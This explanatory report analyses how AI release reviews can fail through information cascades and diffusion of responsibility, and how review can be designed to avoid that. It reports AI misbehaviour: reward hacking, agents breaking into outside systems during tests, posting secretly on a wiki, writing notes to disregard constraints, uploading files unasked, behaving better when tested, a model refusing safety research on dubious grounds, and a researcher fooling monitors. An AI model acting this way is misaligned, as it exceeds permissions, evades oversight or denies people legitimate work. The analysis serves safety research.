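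AI agents may also react to the size of a crowd in ways the evidence does not justify. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) asked a small open model whether to share political posts. An agent shared a post at most 1% of the time when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared it, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the content, when 20 of 100 had. The agents were told to maximize engagement, so the experiment did not test their judgment, but it suggests that adding AI reviewers could change how a later one responds even if the same fraction approves.

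### When every reviewer leaves the problem to someone else

A group of AI agents can also fail because nobody gathers the evidence. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which one manager divided a programming job among eight coders. One job was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while spending no more than $1,000 per patient. These goals conflict because catching that many cases in the test data costs at least about $1,445 per patient.

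Teams usually gave up more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for programs built by single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 but only about one point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at three points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points for the other models. A model's results on its own, or on one team task, are therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave on another task.

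The main explanation for the sepsis results is *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member leaves a shared problem to the others. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients or try to fix it. Across all the models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams. After the researchers accounted for these three behaviors, the difference shrank to about four points and was no longer statistically significant.

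For that analysis, an AI system, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the transcripts and recorded what the agents did. It had access to each run's outcome, which might have influenced its judgments, although it had to quote evidence for each one. On the news task, the same behaviors explained the gap much less clearly. All the agents were also Claude models, so other developers' systems may behave differently.

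Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. In some versions, a coder could not finish a task until a reviewer approved it, and in others the reviewers were also told to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for overall safety, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. In a smaller test on consulting proposals, a similar combination worked best.

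Diffusion of responsibility differs from a cascade because the agents did not need to see any approvals to overlook the problem. It is closer to the model in which testing takes effort and each reviewer relies on someone else's test, although here there may have been no such test. Human release reviews could fail in the same way if one team checks for cyberattacks, another for biological risks and a third for deception. Each team could correctly approve its own part, but the reviews would provide no evidence about how the whole system behaves.

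## Judgements carried from one AI release to the next

When AI developers judge a new model, they usually start from what they concluded about the last one, so an earlier approval becomes part of the case for the new one. If that approval was a mistake, the mistake can carry over even when different people review the new model.

### How an approval becomes a premise

In a pilot report on whether its models might sabotage people's work, Anthropic (2025) concluded that Claude Opus 4 posed a very low but not completely negligible risk. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic also argued that this assessment applied to future models within a specified scope.

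Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives the reasoning in more detail. Its first claim about sabotage is that Anthropic's current training methods are unlikely to produce a model with "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", or harmful aims pursued consistently across many situations. One reason is that many people had used Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier models, some of them for important work, and Anthropic had seen no warning signs of such goals. Claude Opus 4.6 resembled Opus 4.5 in training and ability, so the company expected it to be similar in this respect too.

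Anthropic says this argument works only if the earlier model had similar training, was not dramatically less capable, and showed no significant warning signs despite close attention. The company also says that no single claim in its case is sufficient, and it tested Opus 4.6 separately.

Opus 4.5 and its predecessors also ran or scored parts of those tests. Anthropic trusted these models mainly because people had spent dozens of hours checking their output, and partly because Opus 4.5 had behaved as expected in real use. If Opus 4.5 had a blind spot, Opus 4.6 could pass some tests because of it.

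A judgement about an earlier model should count for less when the new model is very different. Because Claude Mythos Preview was a bigger step up in ability than earlier releases, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) gave less weight to experience with earlier models and rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic also admitted errors in its training, monitoring and evaluation, which it considered tolerable for this model but not for more capable ones.

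By August the rating had moved to "low", according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic has therefore not simply repeated its first verdict, but its August report still judges new models by comparing them with past ones. It describes an unreleased "Model 2" as somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, but as a smaller jump than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. This comparison is reassuring only if the earlier jump was safe.

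Arguments from experience also depend on how much of that experience the company has seen. In September, Anthropic disclosed that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems during a cybersecurity test in January, before the February report. The company learned of this only in August. The incident doesn't refute the February report, because Anthropic has found no sign that the model had goals beyond its task. But both the February and April reports treated a lack of warning signs as evidence when the company generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation records.

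### What "no worse than before" can hide

One misbehavior that appears in successive reports is *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that passes the expected tests and does nothing else. The table tracks reward hacking and the more serious recklessness that Anthropic suspects is related to it.

| Model | What Anthropic reported | How it judged this |
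|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (2025) | A tendency to reward hack, which the company detected only late in training | A reason to build better monitoring tools |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Not significantly more than earlier models, apart from moderately more over-eager behavior when operating a computer's graphical interface | Overall risk very low but not negligible |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Some reward hacking of a kind seen in earlier training, and some concerning actions to get around obstacles | The best-aligned model so far, but overall risk higher than before |
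| Claude Mythos 5 | Severely harmful action in about 80% of runs of a simulated intrusion | Misaligned, but not in a new way |
| Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 | Such behavior in about 30% of runs | Much better than Mythos 5, but still concerning |

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment that links the two behaviors. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that were open to reward hacking. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems to finish its task. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. A habit that looks minor in one model may therefore deserve more concern than its direct effects alone justify, particularly if the next model can do more damage with it.

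The 80% and 30% figures come from a test that Anthropic built after the real intrusions, so they cannot be compared with the earlier rows. The newer models also took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, and Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world. Even so, how the figures are judged depends heavily on the baseline. A rate of 30% is a large improvement on Mythos 5, but it clearly fails a fixed limit of, say, one harmful run in a hundred.

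A baseline that moves with each release can also hide a steady decline. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of test runs, and the rate rises by a fifth with each new release. After ten more releases it is 6.2%. With 1,000 runs per model, a standard significance test comparing each model with its predecessor would miss the increase more than 80% of the time. Reviewers could truthfully report "no significant change" at most of these releases, even though comparing the last model with the first would clearly show the increase.

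Comparisons can be accurate and still mislead if both models recognize when they are being tested. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 reasoned about whether it was in training or a test about as often as Opus 4.5 did, with a moderate effect on its behavior. Suppose two successive models each misbehave in 1% of tests but 5% of real use because they behave better when they suspect a test. Reviewers would correctly find no change between them but underestimate the rate of misbehavior fivefold in both. Anthropic thought it could still detect important problems because, besides comparing the models, it had improved its tests, examined the model's internal workings and watched how the model behaved in trial use.

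People may also relax simply because nothing has gone wrong yet. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that organizations that get away with ignoring safety rules begin to treat this as normal. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, discusses an essay by Johann Rehberger that applies her idea to AI. Rehberger worries that companies let AI systems act on untrusted text, see no successful attack, and conclude that their security is good. This is not a cascade, because it can happen without anyone copying another's verdict, but the two can combine if a second company copies the first one's relaxed standard.

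### What a rival's release shows

Developers' safety policies can also depend on what rivals do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contained a similar clause, which committed the company to acknowledging the overall risk and pressing the US government to act. Anthropic has since replaced that version.

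Both clauses are about *marginal risk*, the risk that one company adds to what others already cause. Neither depends on a rival's release being evidence that the danger is small. A developer could believe that its rival has made a terrible mistake and still conclude that its own caution no longer prevents much harm. In an information cascade, the developer would instead infer from the release that the rival's reviewers had probably found the behavior tolerable.

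Marginal reasoning can still lead the whole industry to accept too much risk. If ten developers add equal amounts of risk, each can say that the other nine account for 90% of the total. In its February report, Anthropic tries to avoid this by also considering how high the risk would be if every developer had models and practices like its own.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival prevents two developers from repeatedly undercutting each other. But OpenAI's minimum standard still depends on the least careful developer, unless the condition about overall risk prevents the change.

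A rival's release may also be real evidence if the rival tested its model carefully. But outsiders seldom know what those tests found, and the results may overlap with evidence they already have. For example, METR published evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. If its methods missed some kind of misbehavior, they could have missed it in both models.

### When the state keeps changing

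Reviewers in the cascade model all judge the same unknown state, but each AI release is a new system, and a behavior that was tolerable in one release may not be in the next. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* similarly calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future systems.

Giuseppe Moscarini, Marco Ottaviani and Lones Smith showed in *Social Learning in a Changing World* (1998) that cascades are always temporary when the state of the world can change, and that none begins if it changes unpredictably enough. Old verdicts lose value because the situation they were based on may no longer exist, so a reviewer eventually does better by relying on their own evidence.

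The simple binary model shows how long this takes. Suppose two reviewers of one release have approved a behavior, so the chance that it is tolerable is 84%. Each later release has one reviewer with a 70% accurate signal, and a fixed chance, c, that the behavior has switched between tolerable and intolerable. While the cascade lasts, the gap between the social belief and 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2c with each release. Once the belief falls to 70% or below, a worrying signal can lead to a block again.

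| Chance of a switch at each release | First later release at which a worrying signal leads to a block |
|---|---|
| 1% | 27th |
| 5% | 6th |
| 10% | 3rd |
| 20% | 2nd |
| 25% | 1st |

If the switch can only be from tolerable to intolerable, the belief falls faster. This assumption might suit a habit that does more damage as models become more capable. If the chance of a switch is 10% per release, a worrying signal would then lead to a block at the second later release instead of the third.

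These results assume that reviewers know how often the state changes. If the true chance of a change is 10% but they believe it is 1%, they will approve 26 releases regardless of their own evidence, when they should do so for only two.

Changing states can also cause what Bikhchandani and colleagues call *fads*, in which behavior shifts much more often than the state does. In the 10% example, the reviewer of the third later release has a 43% chance of blocking, but the chance that the state differs from its starting value is only 24%. A sudden reversal therefore doesn't prove that the new model is worse, because the old consensus may have been wrong or the new signal may be misleading.

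A permanent cascade is therefore less likely because each model is new, but only if reviewers allow for the change. Comparing a new model with an old one is sound if reviewers also measure the new one separately and the result could change their decision. Suppose experience with the old model makes them 90% confident that a behavior is tolerable. A worrying result from a test with 70% accuracy lowers their confidence only to 79%, so they would approve the model whatever the test showed. If the test were 95% accurate, the same result would lower their confidence to 32%.

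Anthropic measured Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview separately, but in September it said that the intrusions revealed more severe misalignment than its pre-release audits had led it to expect. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that both gave the model mixed signals about whether its environment was real and could not be solved within the permitted limits. Measuring each model separately can still miss a change if the tests don't cover the situation where it appears.

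### Who can check the developers' accounts

Academics, evaluators and governments could correct a developer's mistaken verdict if they had evidence of their own, and some do. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.5 sometimes refused to help with AI safety research for dubious reasons, a behavior Anthropic's own tests had missed. In August 2026 the institute also reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during its tests.

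METR has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. In its June progress report, METR (2026) describes how one of its researchers played a misbehaving AI at Anthropic and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. Monitors that also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught this almost immediately. An outsider cannot get this sort of evidence by reading a company's report.

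Even METR depends partly on the developers. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 using the report itself, the system card (the document in which Anthropic presents its test results), nonpublic evidence from Anthropic, outside research and some of its own measurements. METR's measurements of how long a task the model could complete were not collected specifically for this review.

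Outside reviews can also appear after the next decision. On May 8, METR published its review of the February report's section on automated research, a month after Anthropic published its assessment of Mythos Preview. Anthropic may have received METR's comments earlier, but other experts could not have read the review while forming their views of the new model.

Most experts have less access than METR. They can test released models but must rely on what developers disclose about training and internal use. The February report lists outside scrutiny as one of Anthropic's safeguards and gives rough indicators of it. Other researchers cited the company's paper on Constitutional AI, one of its training methods, more than 1,000 times in 2025, and more than 900 posts on the forum LessWrong mentioned Claude. Anthropic acknowledges that these figures overstate how much work is aimed directly at finding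 misalignment. As with the beta amyloid papers, the number of citations does not measure how many people checked the claim.

Outsiders can occasionally use public traces to investigate without a developer's help. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software developers' wiki. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published their findings on September 4.

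Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI had known about the posts for weeks without disclosing them. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had considered the incident similar to misalignment it had already shared. Here a past judgement affected both how the company assessed the behavior and what outsiders could learn. If a developer discloses only what seems new, outsiders cannot see whether a familiar problem is becoming more frequent.

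### The disclosures and the employee letter of 2026

Several events in the summer of 2026 could have broken a consensus that such misbehavior was tolerable. The first was OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in on July 21. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the agents had also broken into another company, Modal Labs, and were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and on July 30 Anthropic reported that it had found three intrusions.

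That first search was incomplete. Anthropic found the January intrusion while collecting records to share with METR, then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. In July it had described the intrusions as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation, but by September it had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. Another company's bad news had led Anthropic to start looking for evidence, and the prospect of outside review led it to find more.

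OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on September 16, describes six more cases and a procedure for reporting others. In one case, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026), an unreleased model wrote instructions in its own notes to disregard its normal constraints. In another, an agent uploaded files to the internet without asking the user. OpenAI said people outside the companies should be able to examine such evidence for themselves. An analyst quoted by ABC News called the procedure a step in the right direction, but noted that it remains internal and voluntary.

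The employee letter "Pacing the Frontier" came out on July 28, between the first two disclosures. Its signatories, who worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

A joint letter can reveal doubts that people would not express alone, because nobody has to speak first. But this letter did not call any particular model or behavior intolerable, and signing it was not clearly an act of dissent. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it (Fortune, 2026), and OpenAI publicly supported its goal in a statement quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, and the later signatories could have known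 who signed before them. The letter is good evidence that many employees wanted a way to slow development, but it should not be counted as over 1,100 independent judgements about the risk.

Both companies paused some of their work afterwards. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause model training. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was delaying a new model, Astra, because hackers might use it to overwhelm human defenders. Anthropic paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier training tasks. It resumed most of this work after adding monitors that can block a dangerous action before it happens, and it set new rules for the outside companies that run its tests. It also gave METR access to records and staff for an independent investigation.

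These reactions do not prove that there had been a cascade, because break-ins at real companies are strong enough evidence to overturn even a well-founded consensus. The companies also had to protect their reputations and prevent further damage, whatever they had believed before.

The companies also did not clearly reverse their earlier verdicts. Many of the changes concerned security and monitoring, and Anthropic still described the behavior as a more severe form of known problems. It had published milder examples in earlier system cards, so some of the contrary evidence was already public. In a simple cascade, others would have seen the approvals but not that evidence.

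Better proof would be a record of reviewers who set aside their own worrying findings because earlier verdicts had been favorable. The closest documented example concerns training tasks. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in use for longer. It did not explain why, but past false alarms could make dismissing a warning reasonable. Suppose only one warning in a hundred has been genuine, and a reviewer's quick check, which is 90% accurate, suggests that the latest one is real. The chance that it is real is still only about 8%. If the reviewer dismisses it and the team records another false alarm, the next reviewer will have even more reason to dismiss a genuine warning.

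## How review can be arranged so that evidence is not lost

Most remedies for cascades have reviewers record their own evidence before earlier verdicts can sway them. The theory behind these remedies is fairly solid, but few have been tested with expert reviewers, and some can backfire.

### First judgements made blind

The simplest change is to have several reviewers each write down a verdict before seeing anyone else's. Each reviewer can then judge only from their own batch, so each verdict reveals that reviewer's signal.

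The following original calculation uses the simple binary model to show how much initial blind review helps. Signals are 70% accurate, the starting odds are even, and the behavior is actually intolerable. The first five reviewers judge without seeing one another's verdicts. Later reviewers decide one at a time, after seeing all the earlier verdicts.

| Misleading signals among the first five | Probability | Chance that the line then settles on approval |
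|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | 3.08% | 100% |
| 3 | 13.23% | 40.86% |
| 2 | 30.87% | 4.66% |
| 0 or 1 | 52.82% | 0% |

With four or five misleading signals, approvals lead by at least three, and a wrong cascade starts at once. With three, approvals lead by one. The sixth reviewer then has a 30% chance of another misleading signal, which starts a wrong cascade. Otherwise the lead returns to zero, where the chance of a wrong cascade is the usual 15.5%. Together these give 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.155, or about 41%. With two misleading signals, blocks lead by one, so it takes another misleading signal just to bring the lead back to zero, and the chance is 0.3 × 0.155. The total is

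0.0308 + 0.1323 × 0.4086 + 0.3087 × 0.0466 = 0.099

The lasting error therefore falls from 15.5% to about 9.9%. If nine reviewers judge blind, the same calculation gives about 6.3%. Having only the first two reviewers judge blind changes nothing, because the second would have acted on their own evidence anyway.

The five blind reviewers are less accurate as a result, giving a total of 1.5 wrong verdicts on average, compared with 1.2 from the first five in an ordinary line. Later reviewers make fewer errors than they would in an ordinary line, so the totals are even by about the twelfth reviewer. If the blind verdicts are only provisional, hardly any accuracy is lost, because all five can read the sheet afterward and decide again.

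When the first verdicts are final, a small group does best with fewer blind reviewers than a large one. *Multi-Issue Social Learning* (2016) calls these reviewers "guinea pigs" and calculates how many would maximize the expected number of correct decisions, including their own. In its example, the best number is 10 in a group of 30 and 30 in a group of 100.

Hiding even one verdict from one person can make a group more accurate. In an example from *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*, most people have signals that are two-thirds accurate, but a very few know the answer for certain. The second person copies the first, who might be one of those few, and everyone else does the same until someone who knows the answer contradicts them. The group starts out wrong about a third of the time. If the second person can't see the first verdict, the third has two independent verdicts to combine with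 their own signal, and the error rate falls to 7 in 27, or about 26%.

The best field evidence for simultaneous voting comes from the US drug committees, which were unanimous less often after they adopted it, though richer discussion may explain much of that change. Keeping reviewers isolated permanently would probably be a mistake, because Agranov and colleagues found that people who already had all the evidence still decided better when they could see one another's choices. Blind judgements are also worth little if reviewers can barely tell good from bad, as with the people who judged news stories.

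### Who should speak first

When reviewers have to speak in turn, as in a meeting, a first speaker who is only slightly better informed than the rest can lead everyone else to repeat the first verdict, whatever their own evidence. In the earlier example, where the first speaker is 71% accurate and the others are 70% accurate, moving that speaker to second place lowers the chance of a lasting error from 29% to about 19%, because the first two speakers then each give a verdict based on their own evidence.

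An old rule for avoiding the problem is that junior members speak first. The Talmud prescribes this order for capital cases in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, and Bikhchandani and colleagues note that some modern courts, including those of the US Navy, vote in a similar order.

Ottaviani and Sørensen showed in *Information aggregation in debate* (2001) that this rule can fail. The experts in their model care only about appearing well informed. Everyone knows how accurate each expert is, and observers later learn the truth. An expert whose signal contradicts a strong consensus concludes that the signal is probably wrong and hides it to avoid looking foolish. When there are only two possible signals, the experts behave as they would in an ordinary cascade.

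One of their examples has four experts whose signals can multiply the odds by the following amounts.

| Expert | Accuracy | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62.5% | 1.67 |
| B | 64% | 1.8 |
| C | 73.5% | 2.78 |
| D | 83% | 5 |

Suppose A, B and C have reassuring signals and D has a worrying one. Their pooled evidence favors "tolerable" by 5:3. If the experts speak from least to most accurate, A and B bring the odds to 3:1. C would then say "tolerable" with either signal, so C's statement adds no information. D's worrying signal outweighs the first two signals, and the committee blocks. If D speaks before C, the odds fall to 3:5, so C's statement depends on C's signal, and the committee approves. A case like this arises about 8% of the time, so the junior-first rule lowers this committee's accuracy by about two percentage points.

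A better rule might be to skip anyone who would only echo the others and return to them later. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that this often helps but can fail. With five experts of nearly equal ability, no speaking order prevents the loss of evidence, because any two who agree outweigh any one of the rest. Members of many review boards are probably also close in ability, so these boards would gain more from having members write down their first judgements than from choosing who speaks when.

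But concern for reputation can also spoil blind judgements. In this model, experts contradict the starting belief only if their own accuracy is at least as high as the initial confidence in that belief. If everyone starts out 90% sure that a behavior is tolerable, a blind reviewer with 70% accurate signals will approve it whatever the batch contains.

Speaking in turn can work better than writing in secret. Suppose two reviewers start out 75% confident that approval is right, and their signals are 80% and 70% accurate. If both write in secret, the weaker reviewer always approves. If the stronger one speaks first and reports a problem, confidence drops to 43%, and the weaker one can then report their signal honestly. If the stronger one reports no problem, the weaker one still approves regardless of their signal, but that signal could not have changed the decision.

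This result holds only if nobody can check the experts' claims. Release reviewers can attach the test records behind their verdicts, which makes an unpopular finding easier to defend.

### Separate reports and shorter summaries

An organization can also keep evidence independent by controlling who talks to whom. In *The Effect of Organizational Form on Information Flow and Decision Quality*, Slezak and Khanna (2000) compare teams, whose members give recommendations in front of one another, with hierarchies, whose members report separately to a manager. Team members have less reason to investigate because they can rely on their colleagues, and later speakers may copy earlier ones. Bonuses for individual accuracy can prevent the copying, but may cost the firm more than the copying does.

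Separate reports prevent cascades only if people keep their findings separate. Slezak and Khanna show that employees may have an incentive to confer secretly, so the firm has to enforce the separation. If enforcement costs more than the cascades would, the firm does better with a team. Enforcement could be difficult in a software company where everyone shares chat channels, and it would also discourage testers from explaining to one another why a result looks odd.

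Arya, Glover and Mittendorf (2006) argue in *Hierarchical reporting, aggregation, and information cascades* that a manager can sometimes learn too much from subordinates. If they pass up only an overall recommendation, the manager is less sure how strong the support for it was and relies more on her own evidence.

Suppose three testers have independent signals that are 70% accurate, while a supervisor and an executive each have one that is 80% accurate. The starting odds are even. If the supervisor learns that all three testers favor approval, the odds in favor of approval are 12.7 to 1, and the supervisor approves even with a worrying signal. If the supervisor learns only that the majority favors approval, the odds are 3.6 to 1. A worrying signal divides the odds by four, so the supervisor now blocks. When only the majority is reported, the supervisor's verdict always reveals the supervisor's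 signal to the executive.

| What each level passes up | Supervisor is right | Executive is right |
|---|---|---|
| The testers' exact vote and the supervisor's verdict | 84.7% | 88.7% |
| The testers' majority view and the supervisor's verdict | 80% | 89.1% |
| The testers' exact vote and the supervisor's own signal | 84.7% | 89.1% |

The shorter summary makes the executive slightly more accurate but the supervisor less accurate. The arrangement in the last row avoids this trade-off. A supervisor can achieve it by writing down what they conclude from their own evidence before opening the testers' report. This is also safer than relying on a short summary, which may leave out the one alarming transcript that matters, much as the shuttle engineers' warning was reduced as it passed up the hierarchy.

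### Paying for evidence

Reviewers skip tests when copying is cheaper, and in the simple binary model every reviewer then relies on a single test. Covering the cost of testing is not quite enough, because a test does not make the second reviewer's own verdict any more likely to be right. The company has to require the test or pay reviewers slightly more than it costs. Doing either reduces the chance of a lasting error from 30% to 15.5%, and the chance falls much further if the company also puts every result on record.

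Recent theory has concentrated on rewarding unpopular verdicts. The bonuses for dissent in *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning* cost little on average because few people collect them. But each person who turns down a bonus makes the consensus look stronger, so the next offer has to be larger, and the offers eventually come close to the full value of a correct verdict. For the bonuses to work, reviewers would have to believe that the company would pay them.

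*Contrarian Incentives and Costly Social Learning* (Ivanik and Lukyanov, 2025) studies people who choose how much evidence to buy and earn a premium for picking the less popular option. Evidence is worth most to someone who would otherwise be undecided, and the premium can make people undecided. In an approval cascade at 84% confidence, a 70% accurate test is worth nothing to the next reviewer. If the reviewer earned a premium for blocking equal to 69% of the reward for a correct verdict, they would be undecided, and the test would be worth up to about 10% of that reward.

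A larger premium would make the reviewer block without testing. Ivanik and Lukyanov also give an example in which the premium depends too heavily on the latest choices. Nobody after the first person gathers evidence, and people alternate between the two options forever. A company that praised its staff for disagreeing with the last reviewer could similarly get plenty of dissent but no new information.

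If evidence has a fixed fee, people eventually stop buying it, even with a well-chosen premium. When the starting odds are even and the fee is 10% of the value of a correct verdict, people buy evidence at most 25 times in total on average, however long the line is.

Paying for a particular verdict is also risky when the payer doesn't know which one is right. *Pessimism Traps and Algorithmic Interventions* (Blum and Diana, 2024) considers a government in this position, which has to offer the same subsidy to communities with different best choices. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (Ravichandran, 2026) looks for subsidies whose benefits last. This is hard because later people may attribute a subsidized choice to the money and learn little from it. Paying for a test regardless of what it finds, and publishing the result, avoids both problems. None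 of this work tested payments on real reviewers.

### Probabilities, reasons and recorded doubts

A form that asks for probabilities can preserve more evidence than a vote. It could ask reviewers how likely the behavior is to be tolerable based on their own batch alone, then ask again after they have read the other entries. Recording the two answers separately helps readers avoid double counting. If three reviewers' own batches point to 70%, 70% and 30%, a reader who started from even odds can multiply the odds and get 70%. If the form records only the second answers, a reader can easily count the first batch three times, because all three answers may reflect it.

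Reasons let readers check whether two reviewers relied on the same faulty test. But they take time to write, and a vivid story may persuade people more than it should. Many people are also poor at judging probabilities, so a company would need to compare reviewers' past estimates with what happened. For rare, serious misbehavior there may be too few cases to do this.

Recording doubts takes less effort. Suppose a cascade has started, but half of the reviewers with worrying batches add a note such as "I approve, but my batch looked bad." Each note counts as a full worrying signal, and approvals without a note also become evidence. As in the earlier example of fearful reviewers, ten such approvals in a row would multiply the odds of "tolerable" by about 15. Without the option of a note, ten approvals would leave the odds unchanged.

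This works only if reviewers don't expect to suffer for their notes. Anonymity can help, but in a small team colleagues may guess who wrote what. A company could instead appoint someone to argue against release. Nobody can infer that person's real opinion from an assigned objection, but the objection may uncover evidence that others missed.

Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest including a reviewer who sincerely leans toward the unpopular option. A moderate bias can offset the pressure to agree and make that person's report more informative, but someone who objects to every release would add no information.

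### Expiry dates for past approvals

An expiry date forces reviewers to look again at an approval that may no longer fit. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a line of a hundred people that has settled on one option. Before the next person chooses, there is a 10% chance that the better option is redrawn at random, and so a 5% chance that it changes. This is enough to make the next person follow their own signal again. The line switches to the other option a little over 9% of the time.

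Some of those switches are mistakes, so letting an approval expire can do harm. If reviewers discard all the evidence behind the old approval and nothing has changed, the next reviewer has a 30% chance of error instead of 15.5%. It is better to let the verdict lapse but keep the evidence, giving less weight to tests of models that differ greatly from the new one. The renewed review also needs fresh tests that could change the answer, because without them it adds no new evidence.

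### The Delphi method

The Delphi method combines several of these measures. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed it in the 1950s for forecasting. Experts answer a question separately and anonymously. A facilitator sends back a summary, ideally with reasons, and the experts revise their answers over several rounds.

Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi in 1999. Delphi groups were more accurate than the average of separate individual answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and about equal in two. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one, and about equal in two. These results are encouraging, but many of the participants were students answering general-knowledge or short-term forecasting questions. Judging whether an AI model's behavior is dangerous is a different task, and reviewers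 may never learn the right answer.

Growing agreement between rounds is not evidence of accuracy. Suppose five reviewers with 70% accurate signals split three to two for approval. If they are shown only the vote count before the second round, all five should then approve, because the three-to-two split makes approval 70% likely to be right. The unanimous result still rests on the same evidence as the original split, so anyone who uses it also needs to see the first-round answers.

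### When more information makes the group worse off

An early announcement can do harm even if it is honest and more accurate than any single reviewer, because it acts like a slightly better-informed first speaker. If reviewers' own signals are 70% accurate and a public finding that is 71% accurate comes out before anyone has judged, the chance of a lasting error rises from 15.5% to 29%.

The first two reviewers become slightly more accurate, since alone they would have been wrong 30% of the time, but everyone from the third onward becomes less accurate. In this model, any announcement between 70% and 84.5% accurate makes reviewers late in the sequence less accurate. A more accurate announcement helps them because it is right more often than an ordinary cascade.

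Delaying the announcement reduces the damage but may not remove it. If the 71% finding is announced after five blind judgements, the sixth reviewer's chance of error falls from 16.3% to 12.4%, but the lasting error rises from 9.9% to 11.4% because the finding starts a cascade sooner. The harm disappears if later reviewers also record what their own batches suggest.

In AI review, the announcement might be an automated tool's rating at the top of each file, or a senior researcher's early message that a behavior looks harmless. Real people would probably copy less than people in the model do. The people who judged news stories gave an AI system's prediction less weight than their own impressions, although the prediction was far more accurate. Still, it would be easy to hide such ratings until reviewers have written down a first view.

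Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest that letting outsiders watch a committee might increase conformity, because members then have more reason to protect their reputations. Publishing the test evidence and first judgements without names would avoid some of this pressure.

### What developers have adopted, and what caution costs

AI developers have partly adopted some of these measures. Under the White House accord's plan, several groups would report to a board committee, which resembles separate reporting, though each company chooses its own auditor. OpenAI and Anthropic have also paid outsiders bounties for finding ways around their models' safeguards, which rewards evidence of weaknesses in particular safeguards.

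The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* called for a new full assessment after a large increase in effective computing power, or once six months' worth of improvements to a model had accumulated, so an earlier assessment did not stand indefinitely. The policy also let staff report violations of it anonymously, but a reviewer can doubt a verdict without thinking that anyone broke a rule.

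There is no clear public evidence that any AI developer or regulator requires blind first judgements or a set speaking order in release reviews, though companies may do more internally than they publish. The closest example from a regulator is the simultaneous voting on the US drug committees.

Whether encouraging dissent would produce too many false alarms depends on what a dissent can do. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 behaviors are intolerable, signals are 70% accurate, and the standard for approval is 10:1.

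| Arrangement | Intolerable behaviors approved | Tolerable behaviors blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees earlier verdicts | 11 | 342 |
| First five judge blind, then everyone sees all verdicts | 8 | 178 |
| Five judge blind, and any one of them can block | Fewer than 1 | 749 |

Blind judgements reduce both kinds of error because they add evidence. Giving every reviewer a veto nearly eliminates wrong approvals but blocks most harmless behaviors, since at least one of five reviewers will usually have a misleading batch. A worrying finding should therefore lead to a closer look, and to an automatic block only if the possible harm is extreme.

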